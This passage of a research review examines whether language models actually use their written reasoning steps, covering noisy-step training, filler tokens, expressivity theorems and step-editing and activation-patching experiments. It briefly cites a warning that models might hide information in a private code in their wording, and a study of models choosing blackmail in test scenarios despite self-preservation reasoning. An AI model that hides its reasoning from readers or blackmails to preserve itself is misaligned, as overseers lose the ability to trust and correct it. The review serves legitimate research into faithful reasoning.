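Other studies train on traces whose final answers are also wrong, which changes what the training rewards. Training on solutions that carry an early mistake through to the end resembles Wang and colleagues' training with noise in the question, which kept their models answering from the written step. Training on corrupted steps with correct answers instead pushes a model away from using the written step.

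In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, that all ended in wrong answers. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's highest accuracy. MATH consists of competition problems, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Training solutions | MATH | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
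| Written by people, correct | 17% | 29% | – |
| Written by the larger model, correct answers | 23% | 38% | 36% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong answers | 19% | 40% | 16% |

The larger model's solutions with wrong answers trained the small model better than correct human solutions did on both datasets where Chandra and colleagues could compare them. One reason they give is that the larger model's style is closer to what the small model would write itself. Having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%. The other reason is that many of the wrong solutions were mostly right. In a sample of ten, six had only minor mistakes. In a sample of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed.

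Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write thoroughly wrong solutions, full of invented formulas. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell steadily as these solutions made up more of its training set. When it was trained only on these solutions, its accuracy was 8%, lower than the 12% it scored before any fine-tuning.

Prasad and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy when half of the training solutions ended in wrong answers. Gemma-3 4B's average over six sets of problems fell from 32.6% to 20.6% with short solutions, and from 42.0% to 29.2% with longer ones. The researchers measured how hard each training set was to learn by its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable parameters the model needs to reach a fixed training accuracy. For the short solutions, this rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion. A model can learn to ignore wrong steps if the answer after them is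 right, but if the answer is wrong, the model is trained to produce it.

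## Tokens without content, and the theory of why steps help

Search logs from a different maze helped a small model find paths through the maze it had to solve. These logs might help because they add positions where the network can compute, or because learning to predict them teaches the network parts of the task. Researchers can study the extra positions alone by using filler tokens, such as rows of dots, which contain no information about the problem and give the network almost nothing to learn. Theorems about transformers establish limits on what either kind of help can achieve.

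### How a transformer computes at a dot

A transformer keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. Each layer updates these states, and attention lets a position use the previous layer's states from earlier positions. A dot is processed like any other token. After a few layers, its state can hold the sum of two numbers from the question, and attention can make that sum available at the answer position, even though the visible token is still a dot.

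Dots add room for parallel work but don't allow longer chains of dependent steps. In a six-layer network such as NanoGPT, other positions can't use a result from layer 2 until layer 3. So any calculation leading from the question to the answer can pass through at most six layers, however many dots there are.

Writing out intermediate results avoids this limit. The model turns its final state into a token, such as a carry of 1, which enters the bottom layer at the next position and can be processed by six more layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A dot doesn't pass on a result in this way because it is the same token whatever the model has computed.

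### Learning to compute over dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a small transformer can learn to use dots in place of written steps. In their main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether the digits of any three strings add to a multiple of 10 in every position. With 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three add to 10 in both positions.

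A written solution lists the sum of every pair, such as 97 for 75 and 22, and checks whether a third string brings that sum to zero. The pairs don't depend on each other, so the model can process one pair at each dot. One layer adds the pair, the next looks for a matching third string, and the answer position then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. Half the examples had the pair sums written out, and the other half had dots instead. With six strings, models could solve the task with or without dots. With 12 strings, the model scored 100% with dots, while a model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, even after five times as many passes through its data.

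In the paper's other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add to zero, but all the digits are shifted by amounts that only the last token of the question identifies, so the model can't add the numbers as it reads them. It scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. The filler here was the shifted question repeated with dots in between, so it had content, but only what was already in the question.

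To check that the model used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained 3SUM model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On a version of 3SUM easy enough to solve without dots, the model reached perfect accuracy with just 2% of them.

The models learned to use the dots when they also trained on examples that showed, in place of the dots, intermediate results the models could compute in parallel. With 14 strings, models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. When the training examples instead included written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots.

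Some researchers call filler tokens pause tokens. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) trained two-layer models to tell whether a string of up to 300 bits has an odd number of 1s. Models trained on the answer alone never did better than chance, with or without pauses. When models were also trained to predict, at the pause positions, whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on, they could handle much longer strings than models without pauses. London and Kanade also cite Goyal and colleagues, who included pause tokens in a model's pretraining and improved its accuracy on commonsense and school mathematics questions.

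### Hidden steps in large pretrained models

Earlier commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without being trained to use it. They put dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet as filler between the question and the answer. The table gives accuracy without and with filler, and how often they could recover the intermediate values from DeepSeek's internal states when its answer was correct.

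| Example question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Values recovered directly | Recovered with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 82.1% | 82.6% |

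To recover the values, they passed the states at the filler positions through the model's output layer, which converts a state into scores for tokens. They subtracted the average over all examples and ranked tokens by total score. Direct recovery means the right values were the two highest-ranked numbers or words. The judge, another language model, was given the top 50 tokens but not the question, and was allowed two guesses.

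The judge may sometimes have worked out the numbers itself. When Brauer and colleagues replaced both atomic numbers in its list with random ones, it still named the correct pair in 39.2% of DeepSeek examples, presumably because the list contained names of elements. The equations contain no such clues, and the judge barely raised their recovery rate above the direct rate of 82.1%. Direct recovery is therefore the safer measure of what the states contain.

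Finding a value in a state does not show that the answer depends on it, so Brauer and colleagues ran a causal test. They paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, then copied the stored internal results at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible outputs in the second run, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

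With the equations, the copying changed 34.7% of answers, but only 6.4% became the answer to the other question, so most of the changes were disruptions. But the copying also raised one particular answer from rank 236 to rank 15, which disruption alone wouldn't do. In the task with two atomic numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the positions.

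The layout of the values also fits the limit on depth. In the equations task, earlier results appeared in lower layers across the dots, as they did when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Dots seem to give the model more room for its usual calculation. The equations need only a few operations in sequence, which fit within DeepSeek's roughly 60 layers.

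### What written results make possible

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the work of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, by writing intermediate tokens. If circuits with about T(n) gates solve a problem for questions of length n, where T(n) is a polynomial such as n², then such a transformer can solve it by writing about T(n) tokens. Its internal numbers need only a fixed number of bits, and the size of its states needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

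In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The position's encoding specifies the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the output. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, possibly different for each question length, but not that training finds them. It also requires every written value to be correct.

Li and colleagues show that without written steps, transformers with the same fixed precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that polynomial-sized circuits of fixed depth can solve. This class excludes parity, the odd-or-even task that London and Kanade used. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little power. With polynomially many steps, and under some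 assumptions about the architecture, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time.

Blank tokens add less computational power than written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that extends AC⁰ with majority-vote gates. The blanks act as storage, and n² blanks provide one for every pair of positions, much like the dots in 3SUM. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), written steps let transformers go beyond TC⁰ to classes that researchers believe are much larger.

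Adding two numbers doesn't require written steps, however long the numbers are. A column produces a carry if its digits add to at least 10. It also produces one if the digits in some column to its right add to at least 10 and the digits in every column from there leftward, up to and including the column itself, add to at least 9. A circuit can check all these conditions at once, so its depth doesn't have to grow with the number of digits.

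### Why intermediate labels make parity easy to learn

A network may be able to represent a function and still fail to learn it. The standard example is parity over a secret set of bits, where the question has n random bits and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the k secret bits are 1. If the secret bits are the first, second and fourth, knowing the first two still leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that has found part of the set predicts no better than one that has found none of it. With 32 secret bits among 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets.

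Written steps break this search into small ones. For the question 01010, the steps are 0 (the first bit), 1 (after including the second) and 0 (after including the fourth), which is the answer. The previous step and one bit of the question determine the next step, and no other bit helps predict it. Training can therefore find the secret bits one at a time.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) formalized this as a theorem about sample efficiency in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*. The theorem covers a simplified one-layer transformer and values of k slightly smaller than n (between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure).

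- Some setting of the weights answers every question correctly without steps.
- Without steps, training needs at least 2^Ω(k) examples, a number exponential in k, to have a better than even chance of beating 50% accuracy. This assumes a fixed number of passes through the data and memory that grows more slowly than nk.
- With correct steps, about n examples (up to logarithmic factors) and a fixed number of weight updates give perfect accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes particular starting weights and training settings.

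The gap comes from learning alone, since the network can represent the function with or without the steps. The gap also depends on the training method. Solving a system of linear equations finds the secret bits from about n examples without any steps, but gradient training with limited memory can't do this.

Extra computation alone was not enough in the experiments of *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024). Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer model to compute the parity of 32 secret bits in a 64-bit input. The model ran 31 times before answering, but it never improved on chance when they trained it only on the final answer. It learned the task when they trained it on every intermediate result and supplied the correct earlier results during training, as ordinary language-model training does.

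Labels can't replace written results on every task, though. Li and colleagues trained models to predict partial results at the positions of the question, but never fed those results back as input. This was enough for shallow models to add numbers modulo 7 in moderately long sequences. When the task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects, only models that wrote the results did well, while the accuracy of the shallow models that didn't write them mostly stayed near 20%, the level of guessing.

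Learning to solve a task with steps doesn't always help a model solve it without them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), a quarter of the training examples included the steps for computing the parity of all the bits, and the rest gave only the answer. After training on over 12 million examples with 50 bits, the model was right when it wrote steps but no better than chance when it answered immediately. The dots in 3SUM worked better, perhaps because the pair sums can all be computed at once and the dots provided positions for computing them.

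### What this means for random digit sums and carries

Random labels give NanoGPT extra positions for computation. At the position for the units digit of 686 + 886, the model's internal state could hold the correct 2, even though the model has learned to give all ten digits about the same probability. The answer position could then fetch the 2 from that state. But a random digit can't carry the result back to the bottom layer, because its value in training never depended on the calculation. Random digits also don't train the model to add a column, so it must learn any useful computation at that position from the final answer.

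Models with random labels learn later than models with correct labels, even though they have just as many positions, so extra positions can't explain the whole benefit of correct labels. Random digits may be poor filler, though. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled counting or alphabet sequences raised accuracy by about ten points less than regular ones on the task with one fact. But Lee and colleagues' detailed scratchpad also beat a row of identical "#" symbols, and irregular filler can't explain that result.

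The theory of learning predicts a later rise, but the exponential gap for parity doesn't carry over to addition. A parity answer is a single bit that conceals all the intermediate results, while the answer 1572 displays the digit sums 5, 7 and 2. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, provide a way to measure this difference. They consider all the candidate rules that answer wrongly on more than a share ε of questions, and define

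I(ε) = the smallest value of −ln P(the rule's steps and answer both match the correct ones).

The number of examples needed then grows as *d*/I(ε) instead of *d*/ε, where *d* measures the size of the set of candidate rules. Suppose the wrong rule that is hardest to eliminate gives wrong answers on just over 1% of questions. If every step is "#", the steps reveal none of its mistakes, so I is about 0.01 and the learner needs about as many examples as it would without steps. If correct steps reveal a mistake on half of the questions, I is 0.69, and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. Random labels fall outside the theorem, which assumes that a fixed rule produces the steps, but they reveal no more mistakes than "#" does.

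Correct labels for addition would hardly help an ideal learner either, because the answer already contains the digit sums, and the carries follow from these and the question. If each candidate rule produces steps that agree with its own answer, checking the answer catches every mistake that checking the steps would. The large benefit that Lee and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from how gradient training works. For example, digit sums written from the units upwards may be easier to predict, or the model may be able to copy them.

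*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* contains a related theorem for models that apply one fixed rule repeatedly. If the possible rules are not too varied (their VC dimension is finite), the number of training examples needed does not grow with the number of steps when the examples include the correct steps. When they include only answers, it can grow at almost any rate up to linear. This resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that longer numbers required more examples in the plain format but not with scratchpads. The number of examples needed also stayed steady in the reverse format, which has no separate steps, perhaps because its answer digits work like steps.

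The eventual full accuracy is less informative. Fixed-depth circuits can add, so in theory a network can reach 100% with random labels, but the theory doesn't predict that training will get it there. The lower bounds for parity don't rule it out, because they apply to a different function and don't cover three-digit numbers. It is also unclear whether the extra positions contributed, since the plain format differed from the scratchpads in more than length. Pfau and colleagues expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, though NanoGPT is much smaller than the models they had in mind.

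Neither theory settles whether correct labels speed up learning because they train the network or because the model can copy them into its answer. An experiment could separate the two by training a model to predict the correct digit sum at each place, but always replacing that digit with a random one in the text the model reads next. The model would get the practice without ever having a correct digit to copy. If its learning curve rose as early as with ordinary correct labels, and earlier than in a control with random labels left out of the loss, practice would explain the difference. If it rose no earlier than in the control, copying would be the more likely explanation.

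## Changing the steps of models already trained

Training on random, noisy or swapped steps changes the model, so these experiments can't show how a model trained in the ordinary way uses its steps. Other experiments take a model that is already trained and, just before it answers, change only the steps it has written or its internal state.

### Wrong digits in a partly written answer

In the simplest case, Lee and colleagues put wrong digits at the start of an answer and had models that write no scratchpad produce the third digit. The table shows how often that digit was exactly right and how often it was within 1 of the correct digit.

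| Change to the first two digits | Plain, exact | Plain, within 1 | Reverse, exact | Reverse, within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong digits | 49.88% | 61.55% | 81.26% | 100% |
| Second digit changed by 1 | 99.85% | 100% | 90.47% | 100% |

In the plain format, the third digit of a three-digit answer is the units digit. It depends only on the two units digits in the question, so the model could ignore everything it has written so far. After random changes, the plain model was right only half the time, and its errors look like guesses. A model that wrote the correct digit 44% of the time and an arbitrary digit otherwise would be exactly right in 50% of cases and within 1 in 61%, which is close to what Lee and colleagues measured. The wrong digits affected the answer, apparently by disrupting the model. A tens digit that is off by 1 is much closer to what the model would have written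 itself, and it did almost no harm.

In the reverse format, the third digit is the hundreds digit, which depends on the hundreds digits in the question and the carry from the tens. The model's wrong answers were all off by 1, so the errors came from the carry. The tens digits in the question determine this carry unless they add to 9, which happens in one sum in ten. In that case, the written tens digit shows whether there was a carry.

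A model that consulted the written tens digit only when the question's tens digits add to 9 would be right about 95% of the time in both tests. A model that assumed a carry whenever the written tens digit was smaller than the sum of the question's tens digits would be right about 71% of the time after random changes and 78% after a change of 1. The measured rates, 81% and 90%, lie between these predictions. The reverse model therefore seems to get most carries from the question but to use the written digits more than it needs to. One could confirm this by checking whether its wrong carries are the ones the altered digits imply.

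### From wrong examples to wrong reasoning

Early experiments with large language models altered the worked examples in the prompt. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer led logically to the answer. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The rewritten solution subtracts 32 from 42 instead of adding them, which gives 10, then adds 35 and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

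With examples containing faulty reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model InstructGPT solved 39.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with examples that had no reasoning. When its answers were right, the steps it wrote were almost always valid despite the faulty examples, so its answers may still have depended on those steps. Accuracy fell to 11.0% when the reasoning in the examples used unrelated numbers and wording.

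To find out whether a model uses its own reasoning, one has to change that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard ways of doing this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, for which it typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning. They changed the reasoning in four ways:

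- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version from another model and let the original model write the rest.
- They replaced all of it with dots.
- They had another model, which had not seen the question, paraphrase the beginning, and let the original model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When a mistaken sentence changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The model clearly used the altered number, but its final choice does not match the result it calculated. With multiple-choice questions, it can be hard to tell whether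 an answer changed because of an edit or for some other reason.

The table shows results for five of the eight question sets. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the points where Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
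|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

So the same model can depend heavily on its reasoning for one kind of question and hardly at all for another. It can also depend on reasoning that barely improves its accuracy, or even lowers it. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, but edits to the reasoning changed answers there more often than on any other dataset except AQuA. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet inserting a mistake still changed nearly a quarter of the answers.

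Dots did not improve accuracy on any of the question sets, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning in this model. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the model storing useful information in its choice of words, as in the private code that Levy and colleagues warn about.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. The pattern was similar on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers of two or three digits each, where writing out the steps changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier problems.

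However, this comparison measures whether a model needs its steps rather than whether it uses them. That may be why Xin, who edited the steps directly, found that size had the opposite effect.

The dots test has the same weakness when researchers use it to decide whether an answer depends on the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version that replaces all the reasoning with a single "...", because earlier work found long rows of repeated dots less reliable. The score is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A model that can answer without reasoning will score 0 even if it normally takes the answer from its written steps.

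### Scoring individual steps

Long reasoning traces can contain hundreds of sentences, and some may matter much more than others. To measure how much each one contributes, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the True-Thinking Score in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They interrupt the model after a step *s*, make it answer immediately and record the probability *p* of the answer it gave after its full reasoning. They then change the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3 to make an altered step *s*′, and do the same to all the earlier steps *C* to make *C*′. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead. The score is

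TTS(*s*) = ½ ( |*p*(*C*, *s*) − *p*(*C*, *s*′)| + |*p*(*C*′, *s*) − *p*(*C*′, *s*′)| ).

The first difference is large if the model relies on the step even when the earlier steps are intact. The second is large if the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Suppose a step repeats a calculation as a check. With the earlier steps intact, altering it might lower *p* only from 0.98 to 0.97. With the earlier steps altered, it might lower *p* from 0.60 to 0.10. The score would be ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, whereas the first difference alone would make the check look useless.

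Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and over a trillion parameters. They call steps that scored 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Few steps had large effects. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

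The score can miss steps that affect the answer through later steps. If a model has to answer after the second step of a ten-step calculation that is too hard to do all at once, it will probably be wrong whether or not that step is correct. Both probabilities, and therefore the score, are then close to zero. If the model continued writing instead, an error in the second step might carry through to the answer. This may be one reason later steps tended to score higher. Zhao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path.

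The score still identifies steps that a model does not need once the trace is complete. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but removing the highest-scoring steps lowered its accuracy quickly.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues also found a way to make models use steps they had been ignoring. They computed a direction as the difference between a model's average internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In cases where the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly despite an altered step, they added this direction to its internal state at that step. At the most effective layer, this made 55.0% of the answers wrong on problems from the AMC competition, compared with 4.0% for a random direction of the same size. The model's internal state at a step therefore seems to influence whether it uses that step.

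Evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. Subtracting the direction should make a model ignore an altered step that had misled it. This corrected 55.7% of the answers, but subtracting a random direction also corrected 26.9%. For a smaller Nemotron model on AIME problems, the rates were 91.2% and 76.5%, so most of those corrections did not need this direction.

### Patching the internal state

Activation patching changes only the model's internal state at a word and leaves the text unchanged, whereas editing the text changes the word and everything the model computes from it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used activation patching in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* on questions that require two to six lookups in a list of facts. The facts are about made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from its earlier training.

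In an invented example of the procedure, Mip's teacher is Tor, Tor's neighbour is Vel and Dax's neighbour is Sul. When asked for the neighbour of Mip's teacher, the model writes "Tor" as its first step and "Vel" as both its second step and its answer.

1. The experimenter changes the first fact so that Mip's teacher is Dax. The model now writes "Dax" as its first step and answers "Sul".
2. The experimenter saves the model's internal state at the word "Dax" from one layer of the network.
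3. The experimenter returns to the original facts and the original first step, "Tor", and replaces the state at "Tor" in the same layer with the saved one.
4. The model continues from there. If it answers "Sul", it has followed the patch. If it answers "Vel", the patch has had no effect on the answer, and any other name suggests disruption.

Both the facts and the written step still give Tor as Mip's teacher, so an answer of "Sul" is strong evidence that the model used the state at the first step as the result of the first lookup.

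In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, patching at layer 8 of 36 changed the answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of 851 cases. Putting the same states at random positions did so in only 11.3%. Patching the fact in the prompt and letting the model rewrite all its steps worked in 83% of cases, which should be about the highest rate possible. Patches applied after the model had answered never changed the answer. Patches at written steps stopped working by layer 20, presumably because the rest of the trace draws on a step's content through earlier layers.

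Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced the name in the text and let the model continue from there. The answer changed to the predicted name in 88.2% of cases. When they compared the two methods on the same steps, 111 answers followed only the text edit and 14 followed only the patch. The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points with two lookups and 6.6 with six. They conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on the steps, especially on easy questions.

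But patching may also understate how often models use the written step. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the text and in the seven layers below, where it can still affect later positions. If a model gets the name "Tor" from layer 5, it will answer "Vel" after the patch even though it is using the written step. The true rate could be higher than 76.9%, and the gap between the two methods doesn't show which one is closer.

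The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of text edits. Its rate for patches fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Part of the smaller model's decline may come from the design. The last step of every trace contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and last steps make up half of all steps with two lookups but only a sixth with six. If the model always followed patches to the last step, and followed patches to the other steps equally often at every length, its rate would fall from 68% to about 47%. The measured fall was larger, so longer chains do seem to weaken the smaller model's dependence on its steps. The smaller model's results cover only the 120 of 250 questions that it solved correctly and in the required format.

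These lookups are much simpler than most reasoning, and two models from one family aren't enough to establish a general effect of model size. The main advantage of this method, and of Xin's text edits, is that researchers can predict the specific answer each change should produce.

### Edits a model would not write

An edited step may differ from anything the model would have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserted edits with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations from the same point and researchers select those with the property they want to study. In decision-making tasks, inserted edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. An edit may therefore have a weak effect because the model responds poorly to text it did not write, even if it uses its own steps. Edits can also exaggerate the model's reliance on its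 steps, as in Lee and colleagues' plain model, where unlikely digits disrupted an answer that did not depend on them.

Deleting a sentence can also mislead because the model may write the same content again later. Its answer may then stay the same even though it depends on that content. Resampling can account for this by checking whether the content returns. Using this method, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether models chose blackmail in test scenarios, although such sentences might seem to explain the choice.

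A model may also correct an error that an experimenter inserts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters one step in a correct solution, removes everything after it and has the model continue. The study distinguishes three outcomes. In error propagation, the model carries the error through to a wrong answer. In self-correction, it repairs the error in the text and answers correctly. In silent bypass, it leaves the error in place but still answers correctly. Checking only the final answer can't distinguish the last two. Words from the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations that propagated it than in those that bypassed it, which suggests that the error's content, and not just the disruption, led to the wrong answers.

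Models differ greatly in how often they openly correct errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into solutions to GSM8K problems. Models from the DeepSeek R1 family left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of errors in GSM8K problems and 81.9% of those in the harder MATH problems.

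The study calls a right answer after an uncorrected error "hidden self-correction". To correct an error, openly or not, a model must process the wrong step and compare it with something else. But the model could also get the right answer directly from the question, without using the altered step. The non-flip rate in small models trained on noisy steps has the same limitation, because it counts all unchanged answers alike, however the model reached them.

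### Steps that repeat each other

Even a model that takes its answer entirely from its trace may give the same answer after an edit if the trace contains the same information elsewhere. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model could solve with its reasoning but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without it, so the reasoning as a whole was necessary.

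Nikankin and colleagues then changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots, paraphrasing it, or replacing its internal state with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy in the reasoning, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps.

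One of their examples shows how this can happen. Chandler wants a bicycle that costs $500, has received $50, $35 and $15 for his birthday, and earns $16 a week. In its trace, the model adds the gifts to get $100 and repeats the $100 before subtracting it. It also gives the remaining $400 several times and checks the division by 16 more than once. If any one of these sentences is deleted, the number is still available in another.

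Removing many steps together gives a different result. Nikankin and colleagues first cut each trace at the point where the model could already answer correctly, and took out sentences that gave the answer away. They then removed as many of the remaining steps as they could. The model still had to answer correctly in at least four of five attempts, and the shortened trace had to remain one it could plausibly write. When they used the model's internal signals to choose the order of removal, they had to keep 18% to 31% of the steps on average, depending on the model and the problems. Removing any one of the steps they kept would break at least one of these requirements.

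Random removal left only slightly more, between 22% and 33%. This suggests that many steps can replace one another, and that a step's importance depends partly on which others remain. If two sentences contain the same result, each will look unnecessary while the other is present, but the model may fail if both are removed.

An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the step. Tests of Lee and colleagues' addition models would have the same problem. In the detailed scratchpad, every later line repeats each digit sum, so changing one copy in a finished trace would leave the correct digit in the others. In the simplified scratchpad, changing the carry from the units after the model has written all the digit sums may not affect the answer, even if the model copies every digit from its trace. The experimenter would have to change the carry before the model writes the next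 column.

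## How far the small-model results carry to large reasoning models

Several differences each limit what we can infer about large reasoning models from the addition experiment. NanoGPT learned addition from a few thousand examples and had seen no other text. A large reasoning model first learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write long traces in its own words, often for problems it can't solve without them.

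### Noisy fine-tuning of a pretrained model

Wrong steps in the fine-tuning data may do little harm to a pretrained model because it can already do the steps correctly. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply a series of operations to a string of Greek letters, such as reversing it or doubling each letter. Each written step contains the operation, the string before it, the string after it and the operations still to do.

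They damaged 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps in the training data. In each damaged step, they deleted two of the four parts, chosen at random, or replaced them with random symbols. The answers presumably stayed correct, because the final answer has its own line and they describe damage only to the steps, but they do not state this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on about 1,670 problems with three operations each.

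| Training data | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 |
| Correct steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| 5% of steps damaged | 99.7 | 97.8 | 90.5 |
| 10% of steps damaged | 99.5 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| 20% of steps damaged | 99.4 | 96.6 | 90.7 |

The damage did not lower accuracy. NanoGPT also reached full accuracy with random labels, but it had to add without help from them, whereas Qwen3-4B probably wrote correct steps and used them. Qwen3-4B solved over 90% of the problems with seven operations, while the model trained on answers alone solved 11%. If Qwen3-4B had learned to ignore its steps, it would probably have done about as badly as that model. Liang and colleagues did not edit the trained models' steps to confirm that the models used them.

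The noise was also milder than it looks from the percentages. Each part of a damaged step had a 50% chance of being corrupted, so even at the highest rate only about 10% of the resulting strings were wrong or missing. Each intermediate string appears again at the start of the next step, and only about 1% would be damaged in both places. So the correct string was still by far the most likely one for the model to write.

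In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 10% noise was enough to make small models answer from the question instead of the written steps, but only after training on 2 million examples. Qwen3-4B went through its small training set three times, and it would have had to do up to seven operations internally to skip the steps. It also needed little training, reaching 91.9% on three operations with a tenth of the correct examples, fewer than 170.

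Liang and colleagues found similar tolerance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They selected up to half of 30,000 worked solutions and, in each, either deleted one step or changed its number.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Correct steps | Half of solutions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
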